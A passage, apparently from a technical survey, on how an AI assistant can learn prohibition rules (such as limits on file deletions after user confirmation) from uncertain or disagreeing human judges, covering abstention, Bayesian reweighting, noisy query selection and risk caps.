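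Laumen and colleagues' 2026 method stores the answers in a tree and needs no list of tables. They tested it on 1,900 puzzles with automata of 4 to 23 states. Each puzzle came with verdicts on 20 random strings and their beginnings, and "don't care" for every other string. Their method solved 1,805 of the puzzles within 200 seconds each, while Moeller and colleagues' method solved 1,073.

The solver's work doesn't take any of the judge's time, so a few minutes of computing would be acceptable. But in the worst case, the number of questions can also grow exponentially with the number of states, and the learner still needs someone to check the rules it proposes.

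### Answers that link two traces

A judge who can't decide whether a trace is forbidden may still know how it relates to another trace. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, let the teacher report such relations. Their learner looks for any one of several acceptable rules, and "don't know" means that those rules disagree about a trace. The learner can also name other traces when it asks, and the teacher can reply with links that hold under every acceptable rule, such as "if this is forbidden, so is that".

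Suppose the judge is unsure about a second deletion, a third and so on up to an eleventh, all after one confirmation. She might still be certain that if two deletions are too many, then three are as well. Without such links, her ten unsure answers could be filled in 1,024 ways. If she links each trace to the next, only 11 ways remain, one for each point at which the limit could fall. The links rule out exceptions such as forbidding cdd but permitting cddd.

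Stan and colleagues' learner puts all the links and gaps into a single problem for a solver. It doesn't guarantee the smallest automaton, but size isn't the main concern for prohibitions. They designed it for checking computer systems, where a program can work out the links. It's not known how reliably people would answer questions about links, and a wrong link could do more damage than a wrong verdict because it affects two traces.

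### Do people abstain on the right cases?

Angluin and colleagues introduced "I don't know" answers partly because of a failed experiment. In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits by having it choose images for people to label. It kept choosing blurs halfway between two digits, which people labeled very inconsistently. An "unsure" option should help with images like these, if people use it when they would otherwise guess.

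Survey researchers have tested a similar option, "no opinion", because they worry that people without an opinion will make one up. In 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported nine experiments from three household surveys. Offering the option did not make the remaining answers more consistent over time or more responsive to a relevant change in the question, as it should have if it removed mainly invented answers. People were more likely to choose "no opinion" if they had less education, made little effort or had already answered many questions. They also chose it more often when they answered in secret than when they answered aloud, so privacy may not make a judge less reluctant to give an opinion.

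These results suggest that many people who say "no opinion" could have given a meaningful answer. However, a few guesses barely change a pollster's average over thousands of answers, whereas a single guess can make an elimination learner discard the right rule. It may therefore be reasonable for a query learner to accept some unnecessary "unsure" answers to avoid such guesses.

Letting people abstain looks more useful when the questions have right answers. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith found in 1996 that people answered general-knowledge questions more accurately when they could skip some, because they mostly skipped the ones they felt less sure about. The benefit depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and it was much smaller for deceptive questions, where people tend to feel confident in a wrong answer.

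A judge who has misunderstood the policy is like someone answering a deceptive question. In the studies described earlier, people who checked game rules and program assertions were about as confident when wrong as when right, so an "unsure" option would probably have caught few of their mistakes. The option may work better for single verdicts, since the slower answers in the kidney study suggest that people notice when a choice is close. None of these experiments let people abstain while judging what an AI agent may do, so how well the option would work there is unknown.

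### Too many "unsure" answers, or too few

A judge who always says "unsure" avoids misleading the learner but teaches it nothing. In 2015, Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou proposed a payment scheme to make people abstain at the right level of doubt. Some questions are tests with known answers. Each correct answer to a test question multiplies the worker's bonus, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. If the multiplier is 1.25, a worker who wants the highest average bonus should answer only when she is more than 80% sure. In experiments with several hundred online workers, the scheme reduced errors without costing more.

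This method is hard to use for contested prohibitions, because the test questions need agreed answers. If the designers used the majority's verdict on cdd as the test, a judge who sincerely held the minority view would lose her bonus unless she abstained or hid her view. Clear traces like d would avoid this problem, but they wouldn't show how she uses "unsure" on difficult traces.

A judge's threshold for saying "unsure" can also change during a session. Krosnick's results suggest that she will say "unsure" more often as she gets tired. But Huang and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people abstained on difficult cases until they had seen enough to make up their minds. They call this oracle epiphany, and in their model the learner can still succeed but has to ask extra questions before the judge settles on an answer. That answer may depend on which cases she saw beforehand.

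An efficient learner asks its hardest questions last, so a rise in "unsure" answers could come from the judge's tiredness or from the harder questions. The learner can tell which by repeating a few easy traces late in the session, in a new format. If the judge is now unsure about traces she answered readily at the start, she probably needs a break.

### What the agent should do in the meantime

The assistant needs a way to act when it reaches a trace the judge couldn't decide on. Suppose it handles 1,000 clean-ups a day, and in 50 of them it reaches a second deletion with only one confirmation. The files' owners would object to ten of those deletions and welcome the other 40.

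| Response | Unwanted deletions | Welcome deletions blocked | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 | 0 | None |
| Forbid it | 0 | 40 | None |
| Ask the judge again until she picks a side, if she is guessing evenly | 5 | 20 | At least 50 more answers |
| Refer each case to a reviewer who always decides correctly in six minutes | 0 | 0, but all 40 wait | 5 hours |

Forbidding is the safest choice when the action can't be undone and waiting does little harm. In this example, it amounts to following rule A. The more the judge leaves undecided, the more forbidding restricts the assistant, so it works badly with a judge who says "unsure" too often. It can also be dangerous if stopping halfway causes damage, for instance when the assistant has moved half a database and the judge was unsure about both finishing and going back.

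Asking again takes little effort and works well if the judge lacked a fact that the assistant can now supply. Otherwise it may only wear her down. Suppose that each time she sees cdd she permits it with probability 0.2, forbids it with probability 0.2 and says "unsure" the rest of the time. An assistant that keeps asking until it gets a definite answer will get permission half the time, although she is unsure in 60% of her answers. The assistant should therefore keep her earlier "unsure" answers on record and count them against treating a later "permitted" as settled.

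The assistant can sometimes ask its user instead. Both A and B permit cdcd, so if it gets a second confirmation before the second deletion, it never enters the unsure region. Some users won't reply, but asking still blocks fewer welcome deletions than a flat prohibition. A learner that has kept the gaps in its automaton can automatically search for sequences like cdcd that avoid them.

Referral suits cases where principles conflict or no standard exists yet, because someone with authority can decide instead of guessing. Referring every deletion separately is wasteful, though, since one decision about whether a confirmation covers later deletions would settle every trace on which A and B disagree. The reviewer should see a balanced set of cases before making that decision. Until she decides, the assistant can leave the second file where it is and tell the user why.

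## Learning a probability distribution over rules

If a judge forbids cdd one day and permits it the next, an elimination learner that records both answers deletes both A and B. A Bayesian learner gives each candidate rule a probability and keeps both A and B, because an answer that contradicts a rule only lowers its probability. Later answers can raise it again.

### Reweighting instead of deleting

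The learner starts by assuming a prior, which gives the probability that each rule is the judge's before any questions are asked, and an error model, which gives the chance of each verdict if that rule is the judge's. In the simplest error model, each verdict is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. After each answer, the learner multiplies each rule's probability by $1-\eta$ if the verdict agrees with the rule and by $\eta$ if it doesn't. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

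Suppose A, B and C start out equally likely and $\eta = 0.2$.

| Latest answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| cd permitted | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| cdd forbidden | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| cdd permitted | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The last answer exactly cancels the one before it, so the learner's distribution again favors neither A nor B. This seems a fair summary of the judge's answers.

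The order of the answers makes no difference. A rule that contradicts $m$ of $n$ answers ends up with a weight proportional to

$$\text{prior} \times \eta^m (1-\eta)^{n-m}$$

At $\eta = 0.2$, each answer from the judge that contradicts a rule makes that rule four times less likely relative to a rule that agrees with the answer. At $\eta = 0$, a single contradiction reduces the rule's probability to zero, so Roy and Huang's learner is the special case in which the judge never makes a mistake.

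Reweighting also recovers from the error in the earlier example, where a judge who holds rule A wrongly forbids cd. After that answer, C has probability 0.67, but the three correct answers that follow raise A's probability to 0.67.

### Choosing questions when answers may be wrong

An elimination learner looks for a question that splits the remaining rules in half. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) adapts this to noisy answers by splitting the probability instead. For each trace, its learner adds up the probabilities of the rules that forbid it, then asks about the trace whose total is closest to one half. In the last row of the table, the total is 0.11 for cd and 0.56 for cdd, so the learner asks about cdd again.

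The idea is older than query learning with human judges. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes how Horstein used it to send a number over a channel that sometimes flips a bit. The sender always reports whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's posterior. Later researchers proved that this choice minimises the entropy of the posterior, a measure of the remaining uncertainty.

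For a slightly randomised version of his method, Nowak proves that after $n$ answers, the likeliest of $N$ rules is wrong with probability at most

$$N e^{-\lambda n}$$

The rate $\lambda$ depends on the list of rules and on the errors. The guarantee requires that one can get from any trace to any other in steps that each change the verdict of only one rule. A, B and C satisfy this, and so do the deletion limits from 0 to 63, because going from ten deletions to eleven changes only the verdict of the rule whose limit is ten. If all the rules also agree in permitting one trace, such as c, and forbidding another, such as d, then

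$$\lambda = \frac14\left(1 - \frac{\beta(1-\alpha)}{1-\beta} - \frac{\alpha(1-\beta)}{\beta}\right)$$

$\alpha$ is the judge's highest error rate on any question, and $\beta$ is the error rate the learner assumes. The table shows how many questions are enough to guarantee a risk of at most one in a thousand when there are a million rules, using the best $\beta$ for each $\alpha$.

| Highest error rate $\alpha$ | Best assumed rate $\beta$ | Questions |
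|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 147 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | about 415 |
| 0.45 | 0.475 | about 16,500 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a typical run should need far fewer questions. At an error rate of 5%, each answer can provide up to 0.71 bits, so about 28 answers could in principle be enough to identify one rule among a million. Nowak also shows that the number of questions needed grows more slowly with the size of the list than his bound for repeating every question and taking a vote.

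The guarantee requires $\beta > \alpha$, so the learner should assume a higher error rate than the judge has, even on her hardest question. A judge who is right 95% of the time overall but nearly guesses on close calls therefore belongs in the last row of the table.

### When the error model is wrong

In Nowak's proof, each repetition of a question counts as new evidence. Suppose the judge misunderstood the policy and permits cdd all ten times the learner asks. With $\eta = 0.2$, the learner multiplies the odds in favour of B over A by four each time, and they end at over a million to one. If the learner allowed for persistent errors, it would count her ten answers as one, and the odds would be four to one.

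Asking about different traces doesn't help if the errors follow a pattern. If a judge holds A but checks only the first deletion, she permits cd, cdd, ccdd and cddd. After these four answers, the learner gives B a probability of 0.98. Her answers contain no contradiction that could reveal the errors, and every further answer of this kind raises the probability of B.

The designers can guard against this error by including it in the learner's list of possibilities, but they have to think of it in advance. Suppose the learner starts with the assumption that one in ten holders of A checks only the first deletion. The same four answers then give B a probability of 0.89. Further verdicts can't raise it above 0.91, and the remaining doubt is correct, because an inattentive holder of A would give the same verdicts as a holder of B.

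The mistake can also be in the log. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for sensor faults and lost data by replacing each recorded trace with a group of traces that differ from it in a limited number of places. A formula has to fit at least one trace in each group. For example, a verdict of "permitted" on a log that reads cdd is compatible with rule A if the assistant really did ccd and the log has the wrong middle event.

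However, Fahim and colleagues' method returns only one formula, the smallest that disagrees with no more than a set share of the data. If that share is one third, both A and B are acceptable, since each contradicts one of the three answers in the first table. The method would return whichever has the smaller formula, probably B. Its output wouldn't show that a stricter rule fitted just as well, but a posterior would.

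### Doubt and disagreement

A probability of 0.7 that cdd is forbidden can reflect uncertainty about which rule a single judge holds, or a known split in which 70% of judges hold a rule that forbids cdd. More answers reduce the uncertainty but not the disagreement among judges.

Anonymous answers may not show which of these is the case. Suppose 1,000 anonymous judges each answer once, and 700 forbid cdd. Perhaps 70% hold A, 30% hold B and nobody makes mistakes, or perhaps everyone holds A and answers wrongly 30% of the time. Either way, each answer is "forbidden" with probability 0.7, so the two explanations fit any set of anonymous answers about cdd equally well.

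A learner that assumes a single rule and a 20% error rate would be very certain of A here. The judges answered "forbidden" 400 more times than "permitted", so the odds in favour of A over B would be $4^{400}$ to one, a number with 241 digits. That would be an absurd description of a group in which 300 people may sincerely hold B.

Asking the same judges again, in disguise, separates the two explanations:

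| Two answers from one judge | 70% hold A, 30% hold B, no errors | All hold A, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden both times | 70% | 49% |
| Permitted both times | 30% | 9% |
| One of each | 0% | 42% |

If all the judges hold A and make independent errors, the chance that ten of them all repeat their answers is about 0.4%. So even a few repeated questions can be very informative.

The truth may be a mixture. If every judge errs with probability $\eta$ and a share $w$ of them hold A, the shares of contradictory pairs and of "forbidden" answers are

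$$2\eta(1-\eta) \quad\text{and}\quad \eta + (1-2\eta)w$$

If 18% of judges contradict themselves and 70% of answers are "forbidden", then $\eta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.75$. This calculation assumes independent errors, because a judge who makes a persistent error about cdd can't be distinguished from one who holds B.

The learner may be unsure about facts as well as rules. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) consider a robot that knows it must visit one region and then another but has only probabilities for where the regions are. If an assistant doesn't know whether a file is backed up, looking for the backup is more useful than asking a judge about the rule.

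### What comparisons hide

Many systems learn from comparisons between two options instead of from verdicts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the comparisons depend on "hidden context", anything that affects people's answers but isn't visible to the learner. Examples include who is answering, what they were told to look for, and lapses of attention.

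They prove that the standard method then ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. If comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, an option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins. Suppose an assistant can delete a second file at once, ask first, or leave the file alone. Sixty percent of users prefer these options in that order, and 40% prefer asking, then leaving the file, then deleting it.

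| Option | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 60%, 60% | 60% |
| Ask first | 40%, 100% | 70% |
| Leave the file | 40%, 0% | 20% |

The learner rates asking highest, although 60% of users prefer deleting at once. Without the option of leaving the file, which nobody ranks first, it would have rated deleting highest. The designers' choice of alternatives can therefore change the standard the system learns.

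The Borda count also largely ignores how much people care. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a college advice chatbot learns from mostly wealthy students that users would rather not read about grants for poor students. Leaving out this information helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the few poor students. Numerical ratings of the benefit to each student could reveal this harm, because fitting them by least squares recovers the average benefit. No method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

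Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each option. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that people prefer option $a$ to option $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several possible scores. These distributions describe disagreement and other effects of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues say explicitly that they don't represent doubt due to limited data.

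In the main experiment, the researchers mixed two sets of comparisons between chatbot replies. People had chosen the more helpful reply in one set and the less harmful reply in the other. The data given to the learner didn't show which instructions applied to which comparison. They then tested the learner on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

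| Model trained on the mixed data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate probability for each score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring means judging each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. Without it, both new models did worse than the ordinary one. Learning a distribution therefore helped only when the system also used it to avoid replies on which the two sets of instructions conflicted.

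### Newer models of disagreement

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in the version with means and standard deviations. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged, so comparisons can't determine how large the disagreement is. Adding ten points to every mean also leaves them unchanged. This is a serious gap for prohibitions, because a learner could know that cdd is worse than cd without knowing whether either is bad enough to forbid.

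Two extra labels provably solve the problem. One records whether a reply reaches a fixed low quality threshold, and the other whether it reaches a fixed high one. If a reply reaches a threshold of 0 in 84% of judgments and a threshold of 1 in 50%, its judged quality must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. These labels resemble answers to membership queries because each concerns a single item.

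Models trained with these labels on a collection called HelpSteer3 chose the better reply 79.9% to 83.8% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 78.7% for the same kind of model trained without them. But on another benchmark, after training on a different collection, one of the new models scored 58.2% and an ordinary model scored 59.3%. Other AI systems supplied the extra labels in these experiments, so some of the improvement may come from what those systems had already learned about what makes a good reply.

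*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents a divided group with several scoring functions instead of one. Each function has a weight, and the weights are right if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the functions that prefer one reply equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people forbid cdd, and rule A forbids it while rule B allows it, then weights of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B match the group exactly. Using A alone would overstate the share who forbid cdd by 30 percentage points.

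Halpern and colleagues tested this on four collections of comparisons. Combining only two to four functions matched the observed splits better than any single function that always picks a side could. Such a function is a fairly weak baseline, because it can't express a 70–30 split, while a single model that outputs probabilities can. Separate functions have the advantage that each represents a coherent point of view. But without knowing who gave which answer, one can't tell whether real people hold these views, since infinitely many mixtures fit the same data.

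### Robots with several possible rules

Robotics researchers have tested ways of acting on a distribution over rules. In 2018, Ankit Shah and others developed a Bayesian method for inferring temporal rules from demonstrations of a task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, proposed another way to estimate how likely a rule is from demonstrations. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, then asked what a robot should do with the resulting probabilities. They compared four criteria:

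- Most likely: satisfy the rule with the highest probability.
- Maximum coverage: satisfy as many rules as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: satisfy rules with the highest total probability.
- Chance constrained: keep the likeliest rules until their total probability reaches $1-\delta$, ignore the rest, and apply minimum regret to those that remain.

Maximum coverage can favour unlikely rules. In one example from Shah and colleagues, two compatible rules have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, and a third rule that conflicts with both has a probability of 0.8. A robot using maximum coverage satisfies the first two and breaks the third. Shah and colleagues recommend this criterion when each rule comes from a different expert, so that the list of rules reflects disagreement among the experts.

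They tested the other three criteria on a robot arm setting a table with eight objects. The arm had to place a large plate, a small plate and a bowl in that order. The Bayesian method had produced 25 possible rules from 30 demonstrations, and the true one was only the fourth most likely.

| Criterion | Rules kept | Robot runs that broke the order | Simulated runs that broke the order |
|---|---|---|---|
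| Most likely | 1 | 8 of 20 | 10,080 of 20,000 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.3$ | 3 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20,000 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.1$ | 4 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20,000 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20,000 |

The most likely rule left out part of the required order, so a robot that followed it failed about half the time. With $\delta = 0.3$, the robot kept only three rules, none of them the true one, and still almost never broke the order. Together, the three rules seem to have included the missing constraint, so obeying all of them protected nearly as well as obeying the true rule.

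The robot lost little by being this cautious, because it could satisfy every rule at once. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives an example with two rules for setting a table, which have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The robot best satisfies both by placing the plate, then the bowl, and omitting the fork.

The robot had to put all the objects on the table, so doing nothing was a failure. But an assistant that never acts satisfies rules A, B and C, because they only prohibit actions. It would get a perfect score if minimum regret were applied to these rules alone. The designers therefore have to include the value of finishing the job in some other way.

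### Acting on the posterior

Suppose the assistant has the last posterior from the first table, with A and B each at 0.44 and C at 0.11. It has two files to delete, and its user has confirmed once. The first deletion is forbidden with probability 0.11 and the second with probability 0.56.

| How the assistant decides | First deletion | Second deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the likeliest rule | Goes ahead | Depends on how it breaks the tie |
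| Allow at most a 20% chance of a violation | Goes ahead | Stops |
| Allow at most a 10% chance of a violation | Stops | Stops |
| Obey every rule that it hasn't excluded | Stops | Stops |

An assistant that obeys only the likeliest rule ignores how probable the other rules are. If the judge permitted cdd once more, the probability of B would rise to 0.76 and the assistant would start making second deletions, although they would still be forbidden with probability 0.24.

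Obeying every remaining rule works well for an elimination learner because its list gets shorter. With reweighting, no rule's probability ever reaches zero. If the judge permitted another 20 confirmed deletions, C would have a probability of less than one in a trillion, but the assistant would still have to obey it and never delete anything. The learner therefore needs a probability below which it ignores a rule, which amounts to setting a cap.

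### Who sets the cap

Shah and colleagues take the cap as given. One can derive it from the costs if people agree on them. If going ahead saves $b$ when the action is permitted and loses $L$ when it is forbidden, going ahead is better on average when the probability of a violation is below

$$\frac{b}{b+L}$$

If going ahead saves the user one minute and an unwanted deletion destroys an hour of work, the cap should be 1/61, or about 1.6%. If the file instead goes to a recycle bin and takes two minutes to restore, the cap should be 33%. One cap for all deletions would therefore be too lax for some files or too strict for others. With a cap of 1.6%, the assistant couldn't make even the first deletion yet, but two more verdicts permitting single confirmed deletions would reduce the probability of C to 0.8%.

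The people who bear the losses should have a say in these numbers. A company that earns money from finished jobs gains from a high cap, while the owners of the files lose when the assistant makes mistakes. It would make sense to let the company propose a cap and the owners lower it, and to prevent the assistant and its training from raising it. A cap based on average losses may also be wrong for harms that nobody has the right to impose on someone else for a small benefit.

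The same cap allows very different outcomes depending on what the probability means. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 second deletions, each forbidden with probability 5%, so the expected number of violations is 50. If the 5% is doubt about a single rule that covers every deletion, there is a 95% chance that all the deletions are fine and a 5% chance that all 1,000 are violations. If it is the share of users who object, about 50 deletions will almost certainly be violations.

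Designers could resolve doubt about a single rule by asking the judge more questions, or by running a trial with ten files, before the assistant does much damage. If users disagree, it would be better to ask each of them what a confirmation covers and remember the answer. Halpern and colleagues suggest a similar approach, choosing the scoring function that best fits a user's declared preferences. They also describe choosing a function at random in proportion to its weight, which they recommend for creative work. This seems a bad idea for prohibitions, because whether someone's file survived would depend on chance.

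### Rules missing from the list

The probabilities always add up to 1, even if every rule on the list is wrong. Suppose the judge allows two deletions after each confirmation. She makes no mistakes, so she permits cd and cdd and forbids cddd. Rules A and B each contradict one of these answers and C contradicts two, so the posterior is again 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. The learner reached the same probabilities with a judge who couldn't make up her mind about cdd, although this judge has a clear rule that the learner hadn't considered.

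Repeating the questions can reveal the difference if the learner checks how well its best rule fits. Suppose the judge permits cdd all ten times she is asked. Under rule A with independent 20% errors, the chance of this is about one in ten million. Her ten answers about cddd are equally improbable under rule B. A learner that looks only at the posterior would miss that both rules fit badly, because A and B remain tied.

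The learner could also reserve some probability for "none of these". This option makes no prediction about a new trace, but under it the judge would repeat her earlier answer to the same trace, apart from occasional errors. After ten consistent answers on each of the three traces, those answers would be about 131,000 times more likely under this option than under A or B. Even if the option had started with a probability of 1%, it would now be nearly certain, and the learner would know to look for new rules.

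Nowak offers a different safeguard. The learner uses a third of its questions for the noisy search and a third to ask about random traces, then picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on those random traces. It uses the last third to choose between this rule and the one from the noisy search, asking only about traces on which they differ. With $n$ questions in total, the final rule's error is on average at most $\sqrt{3/n}$ higher than that of the better of the two rules. This is ten percentage points with 300 questions, so the safeguard is weak for a human judge. It also can't find a rule better than the best one on the list.

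Adding more rules to the list causes another problem, because it changes the prior. Suppose the learner considers B and every deletion limit from 0 to 63, all equally likely. A and C are now only two of 65 rules, and the other 63 permit cdd. The answers "cd permitted", "cdd forbidden" and "cdd permitted" then give a probability of 0.02 that cdd is forbidden, instead of 0.56, even though nobody has learned anything new about the judge. The designers could avoid this by dividing the probability first between broad types of rule and then within each type, but how they divide it is also a choice, and it can affect the result more than several verdicts do. It is therefore worth checking whether the assistant's decision stays the same under other reasonable priors.

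### When the standard moves

The weights above are calculated as if the judge's rule never changes, so they adapt as slowly as a majority vote over her answers. If A and B began with equal weights and she has permitted cdd 20 times, she must forbid it 20 times to make their weights equal again.

The learner can let old evidence fade. For example, with only A and B on the list, it could keep 95% of each rule's probability after each answer and split the other 5% equally between them. A's probability then never falls much below 3%, and three answers of "forbidden" are enough to raise it from there to about 71%.

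But the learner can never become more than about 97% sure of B, so an assistant with a 1% cap would never make a second deletion. A single mistake by the judge also has more effect. If a judge who still holds B wrongly forbids cdd once, the probability of A rises from 3% to 14%, and an assistant with a 10% cap stops making second deletions until she permits cdd again. The 5% is a guess about how fast standards change, as is the length of a window of recent answers.
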